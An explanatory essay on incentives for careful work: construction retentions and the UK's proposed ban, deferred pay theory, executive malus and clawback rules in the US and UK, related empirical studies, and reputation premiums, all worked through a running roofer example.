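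Deadlines also limit invented complaints, because a customer cannot wait until payment is due and then claim to have found a fault. The government proposed that businesses should have 30 days to dispute an invoice, and 72% of the businesses that responded agreed. Some objected that genuine problems can take longer to find, which is true of roofs. A 30-day limit would protect roofers from false claims, but it would also rule out nearly all valid claims about careless work. The government has promised a separate rule for construction.

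### Britain's proposed ban

In 2025 the government consulted on whether to ban retentions or to require customers to protect the money, either in a separate account or with a guarantee. Most responses (87%) supported some kind of reform. Slightly more respondents thought protection would prevent abuse (65%) than thought a ban would (62%). In March 2026 the government chose the ban, which it considered simpler and cheaper. But the cost estimates are very uncertain. The Department for Business and Trade had put the ten-year net cost of its retention policy at anywhere from £86 million to £8.2 billion, leaving out most of the benefits.

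The ban is part of the Commercial Payments Bill, introduced in the House of Lords in May 2026. According to Gowling WLG's *The Commercial Payments Bill* (2026), new retention clauses would become void two years after the provisions come into force, and customers would have to return any money still held under the transitional arrangements after three years. A customer who failed to return a retention on time would owe an extra 50% of it or £40, whichever is more, plus interest. Gowling WLG does not expect the ban to take effect before 2030. The bill had reached its second reading in the House of Commons by 10 November, according to Clarke Willmott's *The Retention Ban* (2026), and Travers Smith described it as still before Parliament on 2 December.

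Members of the Lords proposed capping retentions at 2% instead. BCIS's *Commercial Payments Bill* reports that the government refused, arguing that retentions do not reliably secure quality. According to Mondaq's *Death Of The Retention?*, opponents of the ban reply that retention is the only simple, cheap way to get a contractor to come back. Both claims fit the roofer's figures, since a retention of 1,000 is too small to make him build carefully but large enough to make him replace a tile.

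The main substitute is a retention bond, under which a bank or insurer promises to pay if the contractor leaves defects. The contractor gets his full price at once, but he pays for the bond and may have to give security for it. If the bank or insurer pays whenever the customer asks, the customer can still invent defects. If it pays only after the customer has shown that the contractor defaulted, the customer must again pursue a claim, and *Death Of The Retention?* warns that this may cost too much to be worthwhile.

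Clarke Willmott also lists escrow among the likely replacements, but the ban may cover some forms of it. Lord Leong, the minister responsible for the bill in the Lords, said that a third party could still legally pass on money already due, but that holding money back as security for the supplier's performance could count as a retention. An escrow like the roofer's, agreed between two construction firms, looks like the second case.

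### How long the seller can wait

Even where the law allows it, escrow is expensive when defects take years to appear. The roofer must pay for tiles and crew now. Suppose he borrows at 10% a year to replace the money in escrow, while the account earns 4% for whoever eventually receives the deposit. For losing the deposit to matter to him as much as losing 5,000 today, it must be about 6,600, a third of the price, and waiting five years for it costs him about 1,600. Care costs 2,000 and prevents 3,200 of damage, a gain of 1,200 per roof. The wait would cost more than that gain, so he and the owner would do better without the escrow. A shorter wait would cost less but catch fewer leaks, a problem that also arises with deferred pay.

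Delaying payment is also pointless unless somebody can eventually judge the work. If a dentist filled a healthy tooth, the filling would probably hold, and an escrow agent would release the fee on time even though the patient never needed the filling.

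## Deferred pay: how long to wait before paying

Five years was an arbitrary length for the roofer's escrow. Employers who promise a bonus, pension or shares for later must also choose when to pay. Economists first studied deferred pay as a way to keep workers honest over a whole career, and later asked how long to wait before judging a single piece of work.

### Late pay as a bond

In the theory of Becker and Stigler, an official stays honest because he would lose a well-paid post. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, gives the formula. Let *b* be the bribe, *p* the chance that the employer detects it, *w* the official's wage and *v* what he would earn elsewhere after dismissal. Honesty pays as well as corruption when

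*w* − *v* = *b* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If the bribe is 1,000 and the chance of detection is 20%, the post must pay 4,000 more than other jobs. An entrance fee of 4,000 cancels this advantage and works as a bond, since the official pays it at the start and recovers it only by keeping his post.

Most recruits could not afford a large fee. Lazear argued in 1979 that an employer can collect the bond gradually, by paying workers less than they produce when they are young and more when they are old. Suppose a roofer produces work worth 40,000 a year for twenty years, and his employer pays him 36,000 in each of the first ten years and 44,000 in each of the last ten. Ignoring interest, he eventually receives the full value of his work. After ten years his employer owes him 40,000, which he will lose if the foreman catches him skimping. After that the stake shrinks by 4,000 a year, so by his final year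 he has little to lose. A pension that he forfeits on dismissal would keep the stake high until the end.

When the twenty years are up, the employee would like to stay on at 44,000, but the firm has paid him all the wages it deferred and would now lose 4,000 a year by keeping him. Lazear used this to explain why firms once forced people to retire at a fixed age. Stern and Todd (2000), in *A test of Lazear's mandatory retirement model*, tested the idea on survey data for older American men. They found that firms with pension programmes often had mandatory retirement too, which fits the theory, but their estimates contradicted its prediction about how mandatory retirement relates to early retirement.

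Lang raised a more basic objection in *Why Was there Mandatory Retirement?*. If bonds cost nothing, firms could always make the bond larger instead of monitoring workers for shirking. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* traces the extreme version of this argument to James Mirrlees, who showed in 1974 that in some models the best penalty is so severe that the employer hardly ever has to check. Firms do check, and the same paper cites a conservative estimate that employee theft cost American businesses $15 billion to $25 billion a year in the 1980s. Lang concluded that bonds must be costly. One likely cost also arises with retentions. In year ten, the roofing firm could save 40,000 by dismissing its employee on a pretext, and a worker who fears this will want higher pay.

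### Waiting for better evidence

Lazear's bond would be useful even if the foreman saw every day's work perfectly, because one late payment gives the employee a reason to behave well in all the years before it. An owner who pays a roofer a bonus years after a single job is waiting for evidence about how the roofer did it. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) studies this second reason for paying late on its own. In its model, a worker acts once, evidence about the action accumulates, and the payer chooses when to pay. The discussion paper of the same title (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2019) gives loan officers, credit raters, researchers and chief executives as examples.

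Suppose leaks arrive at a steady rate of 1% a year after careful work and 12% a year after careless work, which gives almost the same five-year risks as before. The chance that a roof is still dry after five years is then 95.1% if the work was careful and 54.9% if it was careless. The likelihood ratio is 1.73, meaning that a dry roof is 1.73 times as likely after careful work as after careless work.

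Inderst and Opp rescale the ratio to 1 − 0.549 / 0.951 = 0.42, the fraction of the bonus's value that a roofer loses by being careless. If the owner pays only if the roof is dry after five years, a bonus worth 1,000 to a careful roofer is worth about 580 to a careless one. The bonus must be worth about 4,730 to the careful roofer for the difference to cover the 2,000 cost of care.

The rescaled ratio is 0.10 after one year and 0.89 after twenty. It can't fall as time passes, because an owner who has watched a roof for ten years can ignore the last five. But it can stay at zero if the outcome looks the same whatever the worker did, as with an unnecessary filling.

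With better evidence, the owner can offer a bonus that is worth less to the roofer. If both were equally patient, the owner would wait until there was nothing more to learn. But the roofer is usually less patient, so the owner must compensate him for waiting.

### The best date for the roofer's bonus

Let the roofer discount the future at 10% a year and the owner at 4%. The owner promises a bonus *b* in year *t* if the roof has not leaked by then. With continuous compounding, the promise is worth *b* × e^(−0.10t) × e^(−0.01t) to a careful roofer today. The first exponential allows for the delay and the second is the chance of a dry roof. For a careless roofer, the second becomes e^(−0.12t). The difference between the two values must cover the cost of care:

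*b* × e^(−0.10t) × (e^(−0.01t) − e^(−0.12t)) = 2,000.

The owner discounts at 4% and expects careful work, so the bonus costs him *b* × e^(−0.04t) × e^(−0.01t) in today's money. Solving the first equation for *b* and substituting gives

**expected cost = 2,000 × e^(0.06t) / (1 − e^(−0.11t)).**

The numerator grows because the roofer is 6 percentage points less patient than the owner. The denominator is the rescaled likelihood ratio. The table rounds the results to the nearest 50.

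| Year of payment | Bonus promised | Value today to a careful roofer | Expected cost today to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,450 | 19,200 | 20,400 |
| 5 | 8,200 | 4,750 | 6,400 |
| 9.5 | 8,750 | 3,100 | 5,450 |
| 15 | 12,900 | 2,500 | 6,100 |
| 20 | 20,300 | 2,250 | 7,450 |

After one year, a dry roof is such weak evidence about the roofer's work that the bonus would have to exceed the price of the roof. The cost is lowest, at about 5,450, near nine and a half years. The general rule is to wait as long as the rescaled likelihood ratio is growing by a larger percentage each year than the cost of the worker's impatience. For the roof, the ratio grows by about 95% a year after one year and 15% after five. Just before nine and a half years, its growth falls to 6% a year, which equals the difference in discount rates.

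The care itself accounts for 2,000 of the 5,450. About 1,100 is profit for the roofer, and the remaining 2,350 is lost because he dislikes waiting. Small errors in the date add little to the cost, which would be about 5,670 for payment in year seven and about 5,740 in year thirteen. The roofer's patience matters much more. If he discounted at 20%, the best wait would fall to under five years and the cost would rise to about 10,500.

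### When ordinary pay is at stake too

These figures assume that the owner pays the bonus on top of the roofer's other pay. They also assume that the other pay is already enough to make the roofer take the job and that the owner cannot reduce it. On those terms, the owner should not pay any bonus for careful work. If a roof leaks at most once and the leak costs the owner 8,000, careful work saves him only about 4,400 in today's money, even counting every future year.

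The owner can do better by making the price itself conditional. Suppose a careful roofer would accept 20,000 today, and a careless one 18,000. The owner could pay nothing at first and about 22,200 after just under a year, provided the roof is dry. By then carelessness costs the roofer a tenth of the payment's value, or 2,000, which is what he saves by skimping. The owner's expected cost is about 21,200 in today's money, or 3,200 more than for careless work, so careful work is now worth paying for.

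This explains why, in the theory, workers with better outside offers should wait less. Their pay is already large, so weaker evidence can put enough of it at risk. It also means that a short wait does not imply a weak incentive, which is a problem for laws that set minimum deferral periods. Few roofers could afford to wait for the whole price, and the owner could save 22,200 by falsely claiming a leak.

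If the worker cares only about his average pay and cannot owe the payer money, Hoffmann and colleagues prove that the best contract needs at most two payment dates, no matter how the evidence arrives. He is paid only if the record on that date is the strongest possible sign of care. When a bonus comes on top of other pay, one date is enough. Two dates may be better when the contract must also match an outside offer and the evidence arrives in bursts. Suppose nobody can tell whether a roof has leaked until a surveyor opens it up in year five. Delaying the whole payment until then would cost the owner about 27,000 in today's money. Paying about 15,300 at once, and 8,200 in year five if the roof is dry, would lower the owner's cost to about 21,650.

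Deferred pay works only if the payer keeps to the agreed date. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2017) point out in an earlier draft that the two sides would otherwise want to renegotiate, because they differ in patience. Once the roof is finished, a careful roofer values the bonus due in nine and a half years at 3,100, while the owner expects it to cost 5,450. Both would gain by settling for 4,000 immediately. But a roofer who expects that settlement will skimp, because he will get 4,000 whether or not he was careful.

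### Workers who dislike risk

A roofer with a family may not want 8,750 to depend on the state of one roof on one day. For workers who dislike risk, Hoffmann and colleagues find that the payer should spread the money over more dates and more outcomes, paying more for a better record. The record needed to earn anything also becomes more demanding over time, because the worker's impatience makes later payments cost more, so they are worth making only for stronger evidence. Inderst and Opp compare this rising standard with private equity funds, whose managers typically share in the profits only above a hurdle that grows each year. If the worker becomes less averse to risk as he gets richer, his pay should respond less to performance at later dates.

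A more gradual scheme need not treat every leak as a failure. With the leak rates above, a first leak after about 23 years is a sign of careful work, because most carelessly built roofs would have leaked long before then.

There is some evidence that firms follow the theory. Inderst and Opp cite a 2014 study by Gopalan and colleagues, which found that executives wait longer for their pay in companies with more growth opportunities and more research spending. This fits the theory if such companies learn little at first and a lot later, for example when a patent office rules on an application. The evidence is weak, since growing companies may also defer pay to save cash or keep their managers from leaving.

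### Paying a mortgage lender once

The investors in *ACE* paid for the mortgages immediately and sued six years later. *Optimal securitization with moral hazard* (Hartman-Glaser, Piskorski and Tchistyi, 2012) works out the best contract for buying loans from a mortgage underwriter who can either screen borrowers carefully, at a cost, or accept anyone who applies. Under this contract, the investors take over the loans at once but wait before paying. They pay a single lump sum if no loan defaults during the waiting period, and nothing if even one does.

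The wait can be short even if the loans last for 30 years, because a pool of loans produces evidence much faster than a single loan. Hartman-Glaser and colleagues (2009 working paper) put the wait at about one year under reasonable assumptions. Their illustrations use 100 loans, each with a 0.5% annual default rate after careful screening. Suppose careless screening raises that rate to 2%. A single loan is then only 1.015 times as likely to survive its first year after careful screening as after careless screening. A pool of 100 has a 61% chance of a year without defaults after careful screening and a 14% chance after careless screening, so such a year is 4.5 times as likely with careful screening. In their formula, doubling the number of loans halves the wait, and halving the difference between the default rates doubles it.

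The contract is harsh, however, because a careful underwriter with this pool would lose everything 39% of the time if the wait lasted a full year. In the model, she does not mind this risk, and defaults are independent once she has chosen how carefully to screen. In a housing slump many loans fail together, so 100 loans provide much less evidence than the calculation suggests. The authors acknowledge that correlated defaults could change the form of the contract.

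A milder, more familiar arrangement works almost as well. The underwriter keeps part of the "first loss piece", the slice of the pool that absorbs the earliest defaults, and sells the rest. In one of the harder cases, the 2009 paper found that the ideal contract improved on this by only a little over 0.12% of the underwriter's value. The published version describes the first loss piece as a close approximation.

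### Departures, successors and luck

Long waits are a problem for employees who change jobs before they are paid. Lazear (1983) notes in *Pensions as Severance Pay* that workers paid more than they produce will stay even when they would be more useful elsewhere. His remedy is severance pay, including pensions that work the same way, so that employees keep some of the deferred money when they leave.

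A bonus must be larger if employees forfeit it by leaving. Suppose a tenth of employees leave each year for reasons unrelated to their work. The bonus due after nine and a half years must then rise from 8,750 to about 22,600 to have the same effect. The firm's expected cost does not change, because the firm pays the larger sum less often. But an employee who already plans to leave will ignore the bonus, and the firm can save 22,600 by pushing someone out in year nine. The firm can avoid both problems by making the bonus depend only on the roof's condition and paying it even if the employee has left.

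By then, however, other people may have affected the result. A chief executive's successor can ruin a good strategy or rescue a bad one. For the roof, suppose that later tradesmen cause leaks at a rate of 5% a year, however well the roofer worked. The total rates are now 6% for a careful roof and 17% for a careless one. The gap is still 11 points, so the best payment date and the owner's expected cost stay the same. But the roofer is much worse off, because the promised bonus rises to about 14,050 and a careful roofer now has a 43% chance of losing it, up from 9%. Unless he is indifferent to risk, he will want more money for accepting those odds.

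In *The optimal timing of executive compensation*, Chaigneau (2010) analyses this problem for a risk-averse manager whose pay depends on the share price on one chosen date. Investors gradually learn what the manager knew about his project, but unrelated events also move the price. If investors have little left to learn and the price is volatile, the company should tie the manager's pay to the price at the outset. If the manager knows much more than investors do, the company should wait until they have learned what he knew. When investors learn quickly at first and then more slowly, the best date lies in between, when the benefit of further learning balances the added risk from unrelated price movements.

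This is consistent with the claim that evidence never gets worse, because Hoffmann and colleagues let the payer use the whole history of prices, whereas Chaigneau's manager is judged on a single price. A board worried about later events could therefore keep the long wait and use a better measure, such as the company's performance relative to its competitors. Chaigneau also gives a reason to wait longer than his basic calculation suggests. A manager may make early results look better than they are, and a later payment date makes this less rewarding.

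Choosing a better payment date helps little when the outcome is mostly luck. Suppose carefully built roofs leaked at 11% a year and carelessly built ones at 12%. The best time to pay would then be after about fifteen years, and the owner would have to promise roughly 356,000, which a careful roofer would have an 18% chance of receiving. The expected cost would be about 35,300 in today's money, to secure care that costs 2,000, so the owner would do better to pay someone to watch the roofer work.

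## Malus and clawback: cancelling or recovering pay, in law and in practice

The roofer automatically loses the bonus if the roof leaks before the payment date. Managers seldom lose deferred pay automatically, because someone has to decide whether the results were bad enough to justify it. An employer can use malus to cancel pay it still holds, but needs clawback to recover pay it has already handed over. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, notes that people often use the two words interchangeably. It uses malus for pay that has not yet vested, meaning it is not yet the employee's own, and clawback for pay that has.

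Suppose a bank concludes that a manager ignored warnings about a portfolio of loans and should lose a bonus of 300,000. With malus, the bank keeps the money, and the manager must sue to challenge the decision. If the bank has already paid the bonus and uses a clawback, it must sue if she refuses to repay, and by then she may have spent the money or gone bankrupt. The bank may also not want a court to examine its own part in the affair. But an employer that still holds the money can cancel a bonus on a pretext, much as a customer can keep a retention by inventing defects.

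Tax can nevertheless make clawback the greater threat. If the manager pays 40% tax, cancelling the bonus costs her 180,000 of take-home pay, while repaying it in full costs her 300,000 unless she can recover the tax. Malus is the larger expected loss only if she thinks the bank has less than a 60% chance of collecting.

### American rules: correcting pay when the accounts were wrong

The two main American rules apply only after an accounting restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The older one is section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (*15 USC 7243*). If a company has to restate because misconduct led to a material breach of the reporting rules, its chief executive and chief financial officer must repay the company any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts first appeared. They must also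 give up any profit from selling the company's securities in those months, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, can exempt anyone it chooses.

The statute doesn't specify whose misconduct counts. According to a commentary on the legal database vLex, a federal court in Texas agreed with the SEC in *SEC v. Baker* (2012) that the two officers had to repay even if they did nothing wrong themselves.

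Congress asked for a broader rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC adopted it twelve years later as Rule 10D-1. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* directs stock exchanges to require a clawback policy from the companies they list. If a company has to restate its accounts, it must recover excess incentive pay from its current and former executive officers. The policy covers the three completed financial years before the restatement became necessary. A restatement counts as necessary when the board concludes, or reasonably should have concluded, that one is required, or when a court or regulator orders one, whichever comes first. The National Law Review explains that a company therefore can't shift the three years by delaying its decision.

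Pay can be recovered even if nobody misbehaved. Cooley PubCo (2022) quotes the SEC as accepting that some officers would have to repay money even though they had no direct part in the error. The SEC considered this consistent with the statute's purpose of recovering pay that the company should never have awarded.

Suppose a chief executive receives 1% of annual profit. The company reports a profit of 100 million and pays him 1 million, then discovers that it counted some sales too early and corrects the profit to 80 million. He should have received 800,000, so he must repay 200,000. Crowe's *Accounting restatement* notes that the calculation ignores any tax he has paid. The SEC also forbids the company to compensate him for the loss, since he would then have nothing at stake.

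Repaying the excess is a weak deterrent if he inflated the profit on purpose. If he thinks there is a 50% chance of discovery, he gains 200,000 and expects to repay 100,000, leaving aside tax. Under Section 304 he would have to repay the whole 1 million, an expected loss of 500,000 at the same odds. But Section 304 applies to only two officers, it requires misconduct by someone, and only the SEC can bring a case. A dishonest executive also risks dismissal, fines and prison.

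Poor work alone triggers neither rule. A bank that lends carelessly may report its profits correctly for years, then record the losses when borrowers default. The earlier accounts were right given what the bank knew, so it has nothing to restate, and its executives keep the bonuses they earned on the bad loans. In the stake condition, the probability of losing the stake for this kind of carelessness is zero. The same is true of a drug company that neglects its research or a manufacturer whose products wear out early, provided the accounts are correct.

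The rule also excludes salaries, bonuses tied only to operational measures, many discretionary bonuses, and shares that vest only because the executive has stayed long enough, according to an article on Mondaq. A board that wanted to protect its executives could move pay into these forms.

On 13 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed a broad rewrite of what companies must disclose about executive pay. The proposal would abolish the boxes that companies now tick on the cover of their annual reports to show whether they have corrected an error and whether the correction required them to review executives' bonuses. Baker Botts' *Less Is More?* (2026) explains that companies would still need a clawback policy covering all executive officers. Abolishing the boxes would therefore mainly make clawbacks harder to count. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Securities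 And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026).

### British and European rules: recovering pay after bad decisions

British banking rules come much closer to basing pay cuts on the work itself. The PRA expects banks to consider reducing pay after misbehaviour, a material error, a material downturn in performance or a serious failure of risk management, even one that caused no loss. Besides the person who made the mistake, banks should consider managers who should have noticed it and senior staff who set the firm's culture. Small banks are exempt.

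| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 | PRA rules for larger banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Restatement resulting from misconduct | Restatement, whatever the reason for the error | Misbehaviour, material error, downturn or failed risk management |
| Who may lose pay | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Current and former executive officers | Staff whose work has a material effect on the bank's risks |
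| Amount | All bonuses and share-based pay from 12 months, plus profits on securities sales | The excess over what correct accounts would have earned | Some or all variable pay, as the bank decides |
| Period | 12 months after the faulty accounts appeared | Three financial years before the restatement became necessary | Five years, or seven for senior managers and large bonuses |

Broad rules are harder to apply, because someone must decide what counts as a serious failure and how much of the bonus to cancel or recover. An accounting restatement at least provides a figure to work from. In the consultation before the latest British reforms, banks asked how to treat managers when their link to the bad outcome was unclear, or when market turmoil or geopolitics had contributed to it. The PRA declined to give more detailed guidance, saying that banks differ too much from one another.

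The reforms in the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) shortened the wait for bankers' deferred bonuses. Senior managers previously had to wait at least seven years to receive theirs in full, and nothing vested before year three. The minimum is now four years for every banker covered by the rules, and part of the bonus can vest each year from the first. The PRA initially proposed five years for senior managers, but cut this to four after hearing from the industry. Stephenson Harwood's *Bankers' Bonuses* puts the typical wait in the EU at three to five years. EU law makes up to 100% of bonuses subject to malus or clawback, although the directive sets no single clawback period.

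For a senior manager with a bonus of £1 million, the old rules required the bank to defer 60%, or £600,000. If that vested in five equal parts in years three to seven, the bank would still hold £480,000 three and a half years after the award. Under the new rules, the bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, a total of £468,000. If this vests in four equal annual parts, the bank will hold £117,000 after three and a half years.

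A bank can also cancel awards from other years, so the total it holds is what matters to a long-serving manager. If she is awarded £1 million every year, the total just after each award falls from £3 million to £1.17 million once the new schedule has fully replaced the old one.

The clawback period has not shrunk in the same way. In 2015, as Markets Media reported, the regulators set it at seven years for everyone covered, with up to three more for some senior managers. It is now five years for most people and seven for senior managers and those with large bonuses. If a senior manager's bad decision comes to light in year six, the bank may still have a right to the money, but it will usually have to recover it from her after it has been paid.

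The PRA justified four years with its own records of how long it took to discover the harm from bankers' decisions. In recent years 70% of bad outcomes came to light within four years, and fewer than half within three. The records omit undiscovered harm, so the true share may well be lower. Still, the fourth year looks clearly worth waiting for, since it raises the share discovered by more than 40%. The case for waiting seven years is harder to judge. The share could rise from 70% to 100% at most, or less than 13% a year. To match the 6-point gap in patience in the roofer's example, it would have to reach about 84%, so nearly half of the remaining harm would have to surface in the three extra years.

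Banks may also apply the shorter schedule to bonuses they awarded in the past. This cannot make earlier decisions more careless, but bankers who have seen one seven-year schedule shortened may take the next one less seriously. The threat of losing pay is weaker if they expect it to be relaxed, as with the roofer who expects the owner to settle early.

### When compulsory waiting reduces care

A law that forces employers to defer pay may not encourage care, even if late evidence is better. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, considers an employee who must both win new business, which the employer sees at once, and check its quality, which shows only later. Compulsory deferral may increase or reduce the checking, depending on how important it is to win business. Their later article in the *Journal of Finance*, *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*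 (2022), applies the theory to banks. Depositors and taxpayers bear some of a bank's losses, so its shareholders may want less care than society does, which gives a regulator reason to intervene. But the regulator controls only the date of payment. The bank can still change the amount and what the employee must do to earn it, and it may decide that care has become too expensive to encourage.

The roofer's bonus shows how a mandatory delay in pay can reduce care. When the owner paid a bonus on top of the roofer's ordinary pay, the cheapest date was about nine and a half years after the work, at an expected cost of 5,450. An owner with an expensive interior, to whom care is worth 5,900, will offer that bonus. If a law then forbids payment before year 15, the expected cost rises to 6,100, so he drops the bonus and the roofer no longer takes care.

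But a law can help when the seller must receive a large payment anyway. In the earlier example, where the whole price depended on a dry roof, careful work cost the owner 3,200 more than careless work. If care is worth only 3,000 to him, he will choose careless work and pay for it immediately.

Now suppose the law requires all owners to delay the whole payment for a year. Careless work then costs about 19,100, because the roofer wants compensation for waiting, and careful work costs about 21,250. The extra cost of care has fallen to about 2,100, because the owner has to pay for the wait in either case and making the payment depend on a dry roof adds little. He therefore chooses careful work.

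The advantage disappears if the wait is too long. With a compulsory wait of ten years, care would cost the owner about 3,650 more than careless work. An owner who values care at 3,500 would have paid for it without any law, but will not pay for it under this one.

The *Journal of Finance* article reaches the same conclusions in a model where the bank can choose any degree of care. Moderate deferral reliably increases care only if the manager has good enough offers elsewhere, since the bank must then pay her well in any case. Otherwise the effect depends on how quickly evidence arrives. Very long deferral always reduces care. The result holds because the bank can redesign the rest of the contract, and would not hold if the regulator could also dictate how strongly pay depends on the outcome.

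Banks can also avoid a bonus rule by paying higher salaries, which malus and clawback do not touch. When the PRA shortened deferral, it suggested that banks might now pay more in bonuses and less in salary, so the change could expose a larger part of pay to bad results. It gave no estimate of the size of this effect.

### What executives did after companies adopted clawbacks

Many American companies adopted clawback policies voluntarily before Rule 10D-1 made them compulsory, so researchers could compare them with similar companies that had none. deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013) found that after adoption, companies became less likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, a pattern that can indicate manipulated figures. Share prices also responded more strongly to their reported profits, and analysts' forecasts varied less, which suggests that outsiders trusted the accounts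 more.

The conclusion is limited because these companies chose to adopt the policy. A company that introduces a clawback may also be replacing its auditor or tightening its controls, and comparing it with a similar company does not remove the effect of changes the researchers cannot see. A company forced to adopt a policy by Rule 10D-1 may improve less.

Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu (2015) asked whether executives had merely found another way to reach their profit targets. Executives can raise reported profit by adjusting accounting estimates, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay, or by changing what the company does, for example by cutting research. After companies adopted clawbacks, executives relied less on accounting adjustments and more on cuts to spending such as research, and the total amount of profit management did not fall. Profitability and share prices improved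 at first, but the trend reversed after about three years.

The stake condition would lead us to expect this. An executive who inflates an estimate risks a restatement and a clawback. If he instead postpones a research project costing 5 million, this year's profit rises by 5 million and the accounts are still accurate. The company may be worse off than if he had inflated the estimate, because it has lost the research. Both studies could therefore be right, since accounts could become more reliable while managers give up useful spending to make the figures look better.

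Harris, Mercieca, Soane and Tanaka tested malus in a laboratory experiment for the Bank of England. Participants took less risk when the experimenters capped the bonus or could cancel it after poor results than when the bonus rose with performance without these restraints. The restraints worked less well when participants had to reach a high target, or outperform others, to earn a bonus. Someone who will otherwise miss the target has little to lose from a gamble. The experiment isolates the effect of the pay scheme better than company data can, but its participants played for small sums over a short time. A banker may wait years to learn whether she will keep her bonus.

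### How much money comes back

The amounts recovered vary widely. In 2007 William McGuire, a former chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealth, agreed to a settlement worth $468 million over backdated share options. It was the SEC's first settlement with an individual under section 304. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, who had run the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, after the SEC had originally asked for more than $4 million. The SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud at the company.

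The best-known case in banking, that of Wells Fargo, involved no restatement. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for, perhaps two million by the first estimate. Regulators fined the bank $185 million in September 2016. That month the board cancelled unvested share awards worth about $41 million for the chief executive, John Stumpf, and about $19 million for Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. In April 2017 the board cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's share options and reclaimed about $28 million that Stumpf had already received.

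The board thus took roughly $107 million from the two executives by cancelling awards and $28 million by recovering pay. Rule 10D-1 would have required none of this had it been in force, because the fees from the false accounts were too small to make the bank's published profits materially wrong. The board was also slow to act: the *Los Angeles Times* had described the sales pressure in 2013, but the two executives kept their awards until after the fine. A board may be reluctant to cancel the pay of the people who run the bank, at least until pressure from a regulator or the press makes it more embarrassing not to.

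### Managing the day the shares vest

An executive who knows when her shares will vest can try to make the company look good at that time. Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto, Groen-Xu and Wang (2018) studied news that companies can release when they like, such as a new product, and found that chief executives released about 20% more of it in months when their shares vested. The news temporarily raised the share price, and the executives tended to sell soon afterwards.

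Boards had fixed the vesting dates when they granted the shares, usually several years earlier, so they are unlikely to have chosen months in which the company would have more to announce. The extra news may have been true, since a chief executive can benefit just by delaying a true announcement for a few weeks.

Cutting investment does more damage. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) used the same feature of vesting schedules and found that spending on research and other investment grew more slowly in years when more of the chief executive's shares were about to vest. An investment may reduce profit now and raise it only after she has sold her shares. Deferral was meant to make her care about the long term, and it may do so for most of the waiting period, but as the vesting date approaches it gives her a reason to care about the next few months.

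A company can weaken this temptation by letting shares vest in small amounts on many dates, or by making executives keep them for some time after vesting. Under recent changes to British bank rules, senior managers' deferred shares can vest every year, starting with the first, which leaves less to gain from any single date. But the PRA has also abolished the 6 to 12 months for which bankers had to hold deferred shares after vesting, so they can now sell them on the day they vest.

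## Reputation: future business as the stake

A retention or a clawback needs a contract, and perhaps a court to enforce it. A roofer with a good reputation has something to lose even without a contract or a court, because careless work may cost him the profit on future jobs. Whether this makes him careful depends on how large that profit is and how soon customers hear about leaks.

### Why careful work must earn a premium

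*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a market in which no court enforces promises and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. If a firm cheats one buyer, all the others soon find out and stop buying from it. Firms will still cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good work, because they then earn nothing extra on future sales and lose nothing when customers leave. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality they can check in advance.

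Customers can keep a seller honest by paying a premium, a price above the full cost of careful work. This works if the premium on all his future sales is worth more to him today than what he would gain by cheating once. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money". Suppose a roofer builds one roof a year and could save 2,000 once by skimping, but his customers would find out within a year. If he discounts the future at 10%, a premium of 200 a year for ever is also worth 2,000 today, so he must charge at least 200 more than careful work costs him. An owner who knows the costs should refuse a lower price, because a roofer who charged it would gain more by skimping.

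The premium need not make roofing unusually profitable, because in Shapiro (1983), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, it also repays sellers for building a reputation. A careful newcomer must sell his first roof at the price a careless roofer charges, and loses 2,000. After that he earns 200 a year, an ordinary 10% return on the loss.

In Klein and Leffler's version, firms spend the extra profit on things that serve as collateral because they become worthless if customers leave, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. Advertising can reassure buyers in the same way, whatever it claims, because a firm recovers the expense only if it keeps selling. Some franchise companies own the land under their outlets and lease it to franchisees. A franchisee who loses the lease for poor service also loses the fixtures he paid for.

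### What delay does to the premium

Customers seldom discover a bad roof within a year. Let *c* be what the roofer saves on each job by skimping, *m* the premium, *r* his discount rate and *L* the number of years before customers find out. If he builds one roof a year and starts skimping today, he saves *c* a year until year *L* and then loses *m* a year for ever. In today's money the saving is *c* × (1 − e^(−rL)) / *r*, and the loss is *m* × e^(−rL) / *r*. The loss is at least as large as the saving when

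***m* ≥ *c* × (e^(rL) − 1).**

The number of roofs he builds each year cancels out, as long as it stays the same. Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), an earlier version of the article, has a formula for whole periods that leads to the same result.

With *c* = 2,000 and *r* = 10%, the premium is about 700 per roof if customers find out after three years and 3,440 if they find out after ten. If they take more than about seven years, the premium exceeds the cost of care itself. But the net gain from careful work is 1,200, so an owner should pay a premium of at most that much, which is enough only if customers find out within about four years and eight months. Klein and Leffler allow for the possibility that the necessary premium exceeds what better quality is worth to buyers, in which case nobody supplies it.

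These figures assume steady sales. Klein and Leffler point out that a growing firm needs a smaller premium, since it has more future business to lose. If the number of roofs grows or shrinks at a constant rate, the formula still holds once we subtract the growth rate from the discount rate.

| Years before discovery | Sales growing 5% a year | Steady sales | Sales shrinking 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
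| 1 | 100 | 210 | 320 |
| 3 | 320 | 700 | 1,140 |
| 5 | 570 | 1,300 | 2,230 |
| 10 | 1,300 | 3,440 | 6,960 |

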